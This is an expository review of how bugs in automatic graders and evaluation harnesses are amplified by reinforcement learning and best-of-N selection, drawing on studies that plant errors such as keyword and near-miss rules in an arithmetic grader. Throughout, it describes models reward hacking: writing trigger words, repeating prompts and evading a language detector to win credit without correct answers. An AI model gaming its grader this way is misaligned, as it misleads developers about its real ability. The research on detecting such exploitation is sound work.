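# Evaluation harness bugs that are largest where optimization concentrates

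## How selection enlarges a scoring error

Developers train and test AI systems with automatic scoring. A model writes a program, a proof or an answer, and a *grader*, which is another program or model, gives that output a numerical score. Papers on reinforcement learning usually call the grader a verifier. The *harness* is everything else that runs an evaluation, including the environment the model works in, the test runner, the timing code and the code that adds up the scores.

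A *false positive* is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct output that it rejects. Measuring either requires an *oracle*, a more trustworthy check that usually takes more work, such as a far larger set of tests or a careful human reader. Many tasks also come with a *reference solution*, a known correct answer that coding benchmarks call the gold patch. If a grader rejects the reference solution to its own task, something is broken, and checking for this takes little effort. False positives are harder to find because wrong outputs are too varied to list in advance.

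Many of these mistakes are rare on ordinary outputs. But developers train on the scores, keep the best of many attempts, or rank systems by them. All of these uses favour outputs that score high, whether because they are good or because the grader overrates them. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a procedure favours high scorers over the rest. Under enough of it, an error that affects one output in a thousand can account for half of the score.

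For a given prompt, a language model is a probability distribution over possible outputs, which reinforcement learning calls the *policy*. The *base policy* is the policy before the training or selection in question. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward used to change the policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of the common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in four steps. First, the model samples a group of answers to one prompt, eight in the paper's experiments. Second, the grader scores each answer. Third, the algorithm computes each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Fourth, it adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative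 advantage less likely. The grader is the only source of information about correctness in this process. When all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the adjustment.

### Random errors and the speed of learning

The mildest kind of grader error behaves like a biased coin. Call an error *random* if, once it is settled whether the answer is correct, nothing else about the prompt or the output affects the chance of a mistake. Let *a* be the false-positive rate (the chance that a wrong answer passes) and *b* the false-negative rate (the chance that a correct answer fails). Write truth as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the score also be 1 or 0. A wrong answer then has an expected score of *a*, and a correct answer an expected score of 1 − *b*. One straight line passes through both points:

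E[score | truth] = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × truth

Statisticians call the slope, *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*, Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that passes wrong answers as often as correct ones, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often.

*J* governs learning because subtracting the group's average score removes the constant *a* and leaves a perfect grader's signal multiplied by *J*. In a large group where a share *s* of the answers is correct, the average score is *a* + *Js*. In expectation, a correct answer beats that average by *J*(1 − *s*), and a wrong answer falls short of it by *Js*. A grader that passes a fifth of all wrong answers raises the average, but the subtraction removes that increase. Rad and colleagues estimate that at *J* = 0.5 training needs roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress.

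Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a held-out set at the first try. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8% with unflipped verdicts, 18.6% with *J* = 0.7, and 13.4% with *J* = 0. At *J* = −0.1, accuracy fell to 0.16%. The paper's title refers to the claim that, as long as *J* is positive, noise changes the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome, or "fate". The runs were too short to show whether models trained on noisy verdicts would catch up with the one trained on unflipped verdicts, and the paper leaves that question open.

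*J* does not tell quite the whole story even for coin-flip errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error in RLVR, point out that the scaling by *J* is exact only when the algorithm subtracts the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the scores, so the gap between correct and wrong answers is *J*/σ, and σ depends on which kind of error dominates. At *J* = 0.3, Rad and colleagues reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. The formula accounts for the direction. On a prompt that the model solves 13% of the time, *J*/σ comes to about 1.55 with false negatives only and about 0.68 with false positives only, because a grader that passes most things produces a wide spread of scores with little information in it. (Very late in training, when nearly every answer is correct, the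 same formula favours the grader without false negatives. These runs never got near that point.)

Two things complicate "rate, not fate". First, many training set-ups penalize the model for drifting from its base policy, with drift usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities. Rad and colleagues show that training with such a penalty settles where the reward and the penalty balance. That point depends on *J*, so extra steps do not close the gap. Second, models differ for reasons the theory leaves out. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though 40% of the questions had their rewards flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where *J* is still 0.4.

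### Systematic errors

Real graders seldom err at random. A test suite that never tries an empty list will always pass a program that fails only on empty lists. This is a *systematic* error, one that recurs whenever the output has a particular property, called the *trigger*. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors by whether their rates change during training. Random error rates stay fixed, whereas systematic error rates change because the model can learn to produce or avoid the trigger. A systematic false positive is an *exploitable false positive* when the model produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues planted such triggers in an arithmetic grader, with results that ranged from a stalled run to complete collapse.

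In the straight-line formula, *a* is now the share of the policy's wrong outputs that carry the trigger, so it depends on the policy as well as the grader. As the policy changes during a training run, the grader's *J* can fall from close to 1 to close to 0 without any change to the grader's code.

How far the error grows has an exact answer. For each output *y*, let *e*(*y*) be the grader's error, meaning the score minus the score the output deserved. Let *m*(*y*) be the probability of *y* under the base policy, *p*(*y*) its probability after training or selection, and *w*(*y*) = *p*(*y*)/*m*(*y*) the factor by which selection has multiplied it. The average error after selection is the sum of *p*(*y*)*e*(*y*) over all outputs, which is the same as the sum of *m*(*y*)*w*(*y*)*e*(*y*), or E_m[*we*]. The average of *w* under the base policy is 1, since the new probabilities must add up to 1.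 A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

E_p[*e*] − E_m[*e*] = E_m[*we*] − E_m[*w*] E_m[*e*] = Cov_m(*w*, *e*)

Selection increases the bias in the average score by exactly the covariance, across base-policy outputs, between how much selection favoured an output (*w*) and how much the grader overrated it. This holds for any method of selection, including training, picking the best of a hundred attempts and publishing only the top entry of a leaderboard, though *w* is different for each.

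An error that is the same for every output has zero covariance with *w*, so a grader that adds five points to every output is harmless for training. An average error of zero offers no protection, because the covariance depends on how the errors are spread across outputs and which outputs selection favors. The limit on the growth is also high. If a trigger appears in 0.1% of base-policy outputs, *w* can reach 1,000 on those outputs, at which point the policy produces nothing else.

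The same identity gives a different result for random errors. Their average is *a* on wrong answers and −*b* on correct ones, so if training raises the share of correct answers, the average error falls by (*a* + *b*) times that increase. The policy cannot learn to exploit these errors because each round of training redraws them. That protection is lost when someone keeps a particular output because of its score. Any random error that raised the score then stays with that output, and the identity must cover pairs of output and verdict instead of outputs alone.

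The derivation also has a condition that is easy to miss. It divides by *m*(*y*), so it fails for outputs that the selected policy produces and the base policy never does. If those new outputs make up a share *u* of the selected policy, a second term appears:

E_p[*e*] − E_m[*e*] = Cov_m(*w*, *e*) + *u* × (average error on the new outputs − E_m[*e*])

A sample from the base policy, however large, gives no information about the average error on new outputs that the base policy never produces. Outputs with a probability of exactly zero are uncommon, since a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, and in Rad and colleagues' model a behaviour that starts at zero stays at zero. But an auditor with 5,000 samples will almost certainly miss a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion. The set of tasks or outputs from which an audit draws its sample is its *sampling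 frame*, and a frame built from base-policy outputs leaves such behaviour out.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a bug makes a grader accept 1 wrong answer in 1,000, and the grader accepts every correct answer. This grader is excellent by most standards. Now suppose we keep only the answers that pass.

| Chance that the model solves the task | Share of attempts that pass | Share of passes that are false |
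|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 91% |

The bug is the same in every row. Correct answers far outnumber false passes when the model solves half its attempts, but if it solves only 1 in 1,000, true and false passes are about equally rare, so about half of the passing outputs are wrong. By the identity, keeping only passes multiplies the probability of each passing output by about 2 in the top row and about 500 in the fourth.

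GRPO can enlarge the error further because it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's scores. If one answer in a group of eight passes, the standard deviation is small and the passing answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 in a group where half pass. Passes on the hardest prompts therefore get the largest advantage, and they are also the most likely to be false. People usually train on hard prompts because the model has the most left to learn from them, so the errors are concentrated in the prompts expected to be most useful.

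As a second example, suppose a trigger behaviour appears in 0.1% of outputs and always scores 1, while honest work scores 0.3 on average. Each training step multiplies a behaviour's weight by exp(0.1 × its mean score), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Rad and colleagues derive an update of this form for training with a KL penalty on each step. The odds of the trigger against honest work start at 1 to 999 and grow by a factor of exp(0.07), about 7%, per step. They become even when exp(0.07*t*) = 999, so *t* = ln(999)/0.07, or about 99 steps.

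| Step | Share of outputs with the trigger | Average score | Average score deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 3.2% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 51% | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 150 | 97% | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that outputs with the trigger are worthless and that outputs without it do not improve. Halfway to the takeover, the trigger has become 32 times as common, but the average score has risen by only 0.02, which anyone watching the run would take for ordinary progress.

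In general, the waiting time is the logarithm of the starting odds against the trigger, divided by the product of the step size and the gap in mean score. Making the trigger ten times rarer at the start adds only 33 steps. Raising the mean score of honest work from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the wait from 99 steps to 691, because the trigger can add little to a score that is already near the maximum. A trigger that worked only three times in ten, on outputs that otherwise score zero, would have no advantage over honest work with a mean score of 0.3.

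The figure of 99 is specific to this update rule and is not an estimate for real runs. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO without the KL term, a rare behaviour grows at a rate proportional to the square of its share. Halving the starting share then roughly doubles the wait, whereas under the exponential rule it adds only ten steps. A low starting frequency may therefore protect a run better than the example suggests. However, neither rule accounts for a neural network sharing its parameters across prompts, which can carry a habit learned on one task over to others.

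### Earlier forms of the problem

Decision analysts studied the one-shot version of this problem before machine learning researchers did. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the manager should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, because it is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for equally good projects with independent, normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimate for three projects, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The notes also prove that the expected disappointment cannot be negative. The chosen project's estimate minus its true value is at least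 its estimate minus the highest true value among the projects. That difference is at least the best project's estimate minus its true value, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

Smith and Winkler also noticed that the curse weakens when the errors are positively correlated, as when every project relies on the same forecast of the oil price. This is the constant-error case of the covariance identity. They recommend shrinking each estimate toward a prior expectation before comparing projects. This works if the prior is sound, but Ben-Haim objects that one needs a source for the prior.

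In reinforcement learning, the errors can be biased from the start. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, modelled an agent that observes a reward altered in some states by software bugs or faulty sensors. In their running example, an agent in a boat-racing game collected reward by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, and it lost every race. They proved that if any pattern of corruption is possible, no strategy can have a worst-case loss below half that of the worst strategy, because the agent cannot distinguish a world in which the observed reward is right from one in which it is exactly inverted. Learning therefore requires either an assumption about where the reward can be trusted or a source of information outside the reward.

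Everitt and colleagues found a partial remedy in *quantilisation*, where the agent picks at random among the options above some reward threshold instead of choosing the one with the highest reward. It helps when good options far outnumber corrupted ones. This follows from the identity, because if selection never multiplies any output's probability by more than 10, a bug that affects 0.1% of base-policy outputs can affect at most 1% of selected outputs. Quantilisation also selects less strongly for good outputs.

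Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this problem in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimized policies against smaller proxy models. The gold reward first rises like the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy and then declines, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which defines *overoptimization* as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain in gold reward. Their graders were learned models with errors throughout, however, so the smooth curves they fitted may be a poor guide to a test suite with a single flaw.

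### The ceiling on resampling

Selection can do its work without any training. A common way to get more out of a model is to let it try again until something passes the tests. With a perfect grader this can only help, given enough patience. With false positives it runs into a limit that no amount of computing removes, because a pass on the thousandth attempt is no more trustworthy than a pass on the first. If a model solves a task with probability π, and the grader passes correct answers at rate *T* and wrong ones at rate *F*, then the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

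*T*π / (*T*π + *F*(1 − π))

and the number of attempts does not appear in it. On the task from the fourth row of the first table, the model needs about 500 attempts on average to get a pass, and the answer it then returns is a coin toss.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the grader and much larger test suites for the same problems as the oracle. The share of false passes rose almost linearly as models' first-try accuracy fell. Even in the limit of unlimited attempts, several models stayed below the first-try accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model. When they set the penalty for a false pass at four times the value of a correct answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even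 ignoring the cost of computing.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the false-positive share rises with the number of attempts allowed, even though each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. This happens because the model solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so the later attempts all go to tasks where most passes are false (see the first table). The share rises quickly for Llama-3.1-70B and slowly for the Code Llama family, and they could not explain the difference.

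*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding because the two concern different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passes that are wrong, which falls when a model gets more answers right. The later paper measures the share of wrong answers that pass, which can rise at the same time because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a grader without access to reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers and only 17% of a strong model's. Suppose for illustration that the weak model solves 10% of its tasks and the strong one 80%, and that the grader passes every correct answer. False passes then fall from 74% of all passes to 17%, even though the grader catches a much smaller share of wrong answers. A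 value of *F* measured on the weak model would therefore be badly wrong for the strong one. Gupta and Joshi caution that this drift is still mostly a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer or tests.

Many graders give a numerical score instead of a pass or fail, so one can try to exceed the ceiling by raising the threshold for acceptance. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much this can help. Raising the threshold lowers both *T* and *F*, and plotting *T* against *F* gives the grader's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. At the strictest thresholds, only the curve's slope at the origin matters. This slope is how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to get the very highest scores. Substituting it for *T* and 1 for *F* in the formula above gives the accuracy in the limit of unlimited computing. For a model that is right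 10% of the time and a grader whose slope is 9, that limit is 50%. The limit reaches 100% only if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one. Choosing the best of *N* attempts approaches the same limit more slowly.

The slope can also be zero, and this case matters most for harness bugs. It occurs when the highest scores go only to outputs that trigger an error, such as a program that a timing bug credits with an impossible speed. Accuracy in the limit is then zero, however well the grader ranks the remaining outputs.

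Accuracy in small trials does not predict accuracy under heavier selection. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracy is measured up to a fixed budget, it could still rise to 100% or fall to zero as the budget grows, because light and heavy selection depend on opposite ends of the grader's ROC curve. In one of their experiments, on a school mathematics problem, best-of-*N* accuracy was almost identical for several graders up to three samples and then diverged.

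They also connect resampling to reinforcement learning. As the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the policy that maximizes a pass-or-fail reward becomes the policy obtained by resampling from the base model until an answer passes, so the same ceiling may apply to models after reinforcement learning. The theorem describes the optimal policy, which an actual training run may never reach. Each update depends on the few answers sampled at that step, so a trigger that never appears in those answers is not reinforced.

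## Errors planted in an arithmetic grader

Whether training reinforces a trigger depends on how the policy changes from step to step. Tracking those changes requires a grader with known mistakes and an oracle that can check every output. Egashira and colleagues built both for an arithmetic task called decimal chain sums, which asks for the value of expressions with three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A few lines of code can check each answer exactly, so the oracle takes very little compute. They added mistakes to this correct grader, usually one kind per run, and trained models on the faulty scores. Throughout each run, they also recorded the correct scores.

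The experiments trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step sampled four answers to each of 64 questions, for a total of 256 answers, and a full run lasted 500 steps. No question was repeated, so the training samples also gave a fresh estimate of the grader's error rates at every step. The questions were difficult enough that both models began near 20% correct, and training with the correct grader raised this to about 90%.

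Some of the planted errors were random, with the grader flipping 20% or 50% of its verdicts on either wrong answers or correct ones. The systematic false negatives affected correct answers written in a particular way. One rule rejected answers that used the LaTeX marker for a displayed equation, and another rejected all answers in English. The two main kinds of systematic false positive came from a near-miss rule and a keyword rule. The near-miss rule accepted wrong answers within a set relative distance of the truth, as a grader with a loose numerical tolerance would. The keyword rule accepted any output that contained a chosen word, to imitate language-model graders that a single word can sway.

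### Delay, plateau and collapse

After training, each model answered 500 new questions 16 times each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Half of wrong answers pass, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Half of correct answers fail, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Correct answers with a displayed equation fail | 85.2 | 93.0 |
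| Answers within 10% of the truth pass | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Outputs containing "Certainly" pass | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Outputs containing "python" pass | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues classify the runs by how true accuracy changes over time. In a *delayed* run, accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends near it. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then levels off well below the clean run. In a *collapse*, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero.

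Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delay, but OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run when half of its correct answers were rejected. That was also below its run with half of the wrong answers accepted. Rad and colleagues found the opposite order. The formula *J*/σ from the previous section predicts this reversal once a model solves more than half of its questions. This explanation is tentative because Qwen's two results differ by only two points, in the other direction.

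Systematic false negatives withhold credit from correct answers but don't reward wrong ones, so the model can raise its score only by answering correctly in a form the grader accepts. Even the rule against English, which at first rejected nearly every correct answer, only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its English with repeated words, which caused the language detector to misclassify it.

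By about step 50, the grader's near-miss rule accepted almost every wrong answer the model gave. All four answers to a question then usually scored 1, which made their advantages zero, so the model stopped improving. It did not get worse, because getting close to the right answer still takes mostly correct arithmetic.

The two keyword bugs differ by a single word, but one produced a plateau and the other a collapse. In both cases the models changed more of their answer than the keyword. With "Certainly", they learned to open with the word and then work through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", they learned to write a short program, which they could not run, so the output they reported was arbitrary. In one example the model set up the sum above as a program and gave the result as −33.054. The correct answer is 79.637.

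The plateau reduced Qwen's reliability more than its ability. Given 16 attempts, the model trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% for the model trained on correct scores and 4.0% for the model trained on "python".

### Conditional advantage

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t*. Let *S*ₜ be the set of sampled outputs that contain the trigger, and let *A*\*(*y*) be the advantage that output *y* would have if the oracle had done the scoring. Then

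*C*(*t*) = (1/|*S*ₜ|) × Σ *A*\*(*y*), summed over the outputs *y* in *S*ₜ

*C*(*t*) is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the other answers to the same question, and negative if they tend to be worse. In a hypothetical group of eight answers, four of them correct, the oracle scores have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

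| Answer | Correct | Oracle advantage | "Certainly" | "python" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | +1 | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | +1 | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | +1 | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | +1 | no | yes |
| 5 | no | −1 | yes | no |
| 6 | no | −1 | no | yes |
| 7 | no | −1 | no | yes |
| 8 | no | −1 | no | yes |

For "Certainly", *C* = (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = +0.5. For "python", *C* = (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. Each word appears in half of the answers. If training made the policy use the trigger every time and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise from 50% to 75% with "Certainly" and fall to 25% with "python". Every output would then pass, so the scores would contain no information that could correct the policy.

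The trigger's starting frequency matters as well. Egashira and colleagues sampled 10,240 answers from OLMo before training and listed the three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then ran a separate training run for each of about 60 phrases, with that phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes:

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | *C*(*t*) | Final true accuracy |
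|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but with the one that was twice as common, the model collapsed into repeating its instructions without answering. The difference makes sense because an output with the trigger scores 1, as does a correct answer without it, so the trigger improves the score only of wrong answers. When the trigger is scarce, correct answers receive most of the early rewards, accuracy climbs, and the trigger's benefit shrinks. A scarce trigger can still spread if it tends to occur in correct answers, because rewarding those answers also makes the phrase more common, which is how "add the first" caused a plateau.

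The four runs do not support Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. The run with the lowest product ended at 2% accuracy, while the others, in increasing order of product, ended at 89%, 72% and 68%. It is safer to treat the two quantities as separate warning signs.

Simple selection does not explain the collapse either. Before training, OLMo answered 16.2% of questions correctly, and 12.8% of its outputs contained "reason step by". If we kept only the outputs that this faulty grader accepts, at least 16.2/(16.2 + 12.8), or 56%, of them would be correct. After training on the same grader, only 2% were correct, probably because a network shares its parameters across questions and repeating a prompt is much easier to learn than adding decimals. Calculations that treat each output as a separate item to keep or drop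 can therefore understate the damage.

The model also has to be able to produce the trigger. When Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, it never wrote "python", so the bug that ruined the other two models had no effect. The near-miss rule, which only stalled the other two, made this model collapse at every tolerance except the tightest, one part in 10,000. Triggers based on length were hard to hit. When the grader accepted any output whose length fell in a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and the bug only delayed training. The exceptions were wide ranges and ranges near 300, which is about the length outputs reach under a correct grader.

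Unreliable triggers also did less harm. When "python" earned a pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally, probably because honest attempts came to earn more reward.

### A smaller error region that does more damage

A grader that accepts fewer wrong answers can lead to worse final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues cut the near-miss rule's accepted interval in half, keeping only the part above the true answer or only the part below. If the truth is 80 and the tolerance is 10%, the original rule accepts everything from 72 to 88, and the upper half accepts 80 to 88. The new rule accepts no wrong answer that the old one rejected, and its initial false-positive rate is lower, but it led to worse final accuracy than the full interval, especially for OLMo.

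The likely cause is where the true value falls within the accepted interval. Under the symmetric rule it is at the centre, so a model that aims for it and sometimes misses still passes. Under the one-sided rule it is at the edge. Suppose a model's answers scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 4% of the true value. If the model aims at the true value, it passes about 99% of the time under the symmetric rule but only 49% under the one-sided rule. Aiming 5% too high raises the one-sided pass rate to 79%. The one-sided rule therefore rewards a consistent bias, while the symmetric rule only tolerates inaccuracy. Egashira and colleagues also suggest that the one-sided rule pushes models to overestimate or underestimate, though they did not test this explanation separately.

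A patch that removes some of a grader's false positives can therefore make training worse, even if it introduces no new errors. The grader's measured error rate would still fall.

### Alternating with an oracle

If using the oracle throughout is impractical, it can be used occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with the correct one at regular intervals. One oracle step in every ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. With "python", training on that schedule still collapsed, only slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required using the oracle every second step.

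In most of these runs, the models learned to produce the trigger together with the correct answer. The faulty grader's false-positive rate still rose to 1, meaning it would have accepted any wrong answer the model gave. Once it passed everything, its steps had no effect and the models learned only from the oracle steps, which is why the result looks like a slow version of clean training. High accuracy at the end of a run is therefore poor evidence that the model has not learned the bug.

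### Random noise for comparison

Random errors do far less harm, even at much higher rates. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics with 40% of its rewards flipped. They flipped rewards by question, so every answer to an affected question received the opposite of the score it deserved. The model's peak score was less than four points lower than without the flipping, and training failed only at 50%, where the reward carries no information.

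Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, repeated the test on short Python problems with Qwen3 8B and several runs per setting. The score, the average share of unit tests passed, was 0.487 before training.

| Share of groups flipped | Score late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

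With few runs and only 90 evaluation problems, the true drop at 20% could be as large as three points. Even so, inverting nearly a third of all groups lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about two points, whereas the "python" bug lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by 85.

Plesner and colleagues explain the tolerance with a calculation. If every score *r* in a group becomes 1 − *r*, each answer's distance from the group average changes sign but keeps its size, and the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage is therefore multiplied by −1. When this happens to a share *p* of groups, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one, which is the factor *J* again. At *p* = 0.3, the average advantage has the correct sign and 40% of its correct size.

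Flipping the scores of individual answers differs from flipping those of whole groups because it changes how the answers in a group rank. Lv and colleagues expected such flips to have little effect on the final result, but Plesner and colleagues found them more harmful than group flips. At a rate of 10%, the best score averaged 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with group flips and 0.900 with clean training, although the first figure comes from only two runs. Plesner and colleagues also state that none of their flips imitates a persistent blind spot, the kind of error Egashira and colleagues planted.

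Lv and colleagues also ran a kind of keyword experiment on a real mathematics task. They replaced the answer check with a list of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that", and rewarded the model for each phrase it used, minus a penalty for repetition, whether or not its answer was right. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from about 5% to 70.2%, close to the 75.9% reached with a correct grader. The phrases evidently had a high conditional advantage, since the model tended to use them when it solved the problem. Accuracy then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it hit the length limit, in some cases after it had found the right answer. A conditional advantage measured before training can thus change sign once the model produces the trigger in quantities that the base policy never did.

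### How far the arithmetic results carry

Gupta and Joshi's review covers 58 studies, including these experiments, and concludes that the structure of an error determines what kind of effect it has on training, while its rate determines how severe the harm is. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are very rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger, such as wrong reference answers, gradually reduce accuracy or have little effect. This distinction resolves an apparent dispute in the literature. Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough, and Zhu and Kang (2026) call noisy data destructive, but Zhu and Kang used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, which stay the same every time a question comes up.

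The review takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so it does not independently support those categories. The other training runs it classifies this way are independent, and some used graders whose errors nobody planted. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and several central results rest on a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on graders for long agentic tasks.

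The reliance on Qwen matters most for the claim that random noise is harmless. The review describes a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. One disputed explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that improves under random rewards will appear to tolerate almost any grader. Lv and colleagues got their result on the same benchmark with a closely related model, and the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B mentioned earlier also comes from their experiments.

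A single collapse from a low starting error rate is enough to show that a low rate does not guarantee safety, and Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. Their specific numbers are less likely to carry over to other settings. Any model can write "Certainly" on its first attempt, whereas exploiting a flaw in a test runner may take several correct steps in a row. The planted keywords also worked on every question, while real flaws often affect only some tasks. Finally, arithmetic gives a model little to fall back on once it stops calculating, which may make collapse more complete than it would be elsewhere.

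The trigger experiment also covered a limited range of frequencies. Its rarest phrase appeared in about one output in twenty. Harness bugs can start out thousands of times rarer, and the experiment gives no basis for extrapolating that far. *SimHack* (2026), which studied how to predict such exploitation before training, found that exploitation can take longer to dominate a policy that starts with a higher rate of it than one that starts with a lower rate. Varying the learning rate, task order or number of sampled answers also changed the timing substantially, even with the same starting policy.

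Conditional advantage has some support outside arithmetic. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a language model that graded open-ended tasks. They measured how strongly each bias was associated with real success at the task early in training. Models began to exploit the strongly associated biases first, in one case by step 68, and the weakly associated ones much later, in one case at step 478. Egashira and colleagues stopped their phrase experiments at 300 steps or earlier. "Let me verify" did no harm in that time, and with accuracy at 89% the model had little to gain from it, but runs that short would have missed an exploit that starts at step 478.

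## Weak tests used as the training reward

Unit tests written for coding datasets contain unintentional systematic errors. In experiments with such errors, weak tests on short Python tasks inflated the training score but did not measurably harm the model's ability. On logic puzzles, however, a checker with a single gap led a model to collect reward without solving the puzzles.

### Original and extra tests on MBPP

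The short Python tasks in MBPP come with about three tests each, and MBPP+ later added about 105 more per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used the two sets to isolate how weak tests affect training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, twice for each of five random seeds. One run in each pair took its reward from the original tests and the other from the extra tests alone. The runs were otherwise identical, and each lasted 400 steps. Zhang also used the extra tests as the oracle, to count false positives during training and to score the trained models on 292 held-out tasks from MBPP and HumanEval+, a similar extension of HumanEval.

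Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main measurements and the criteria for judging them before seeing the results. The main criterion required 95% confidence that the models trained on the extra tests led by less than 1.5 points on held-out tasks. Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, went through the same procedure under a registration that predates their data.

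During training, the original tests gave a reward 8.37 percentage points more often than the extra tests did. In Zhang's figures, when the original tests were the reward, 50.0% of all programs passed both sets of tests and another 8.8% passed only the original tests, for a total pass rate of 58.8%. When the extra tests were the reward, 50.4% of programs passed them. False positives therefore account for the whole inflation. Treating the training score on the original tests as the model's success rate would overestimate that rate by about a sixth.

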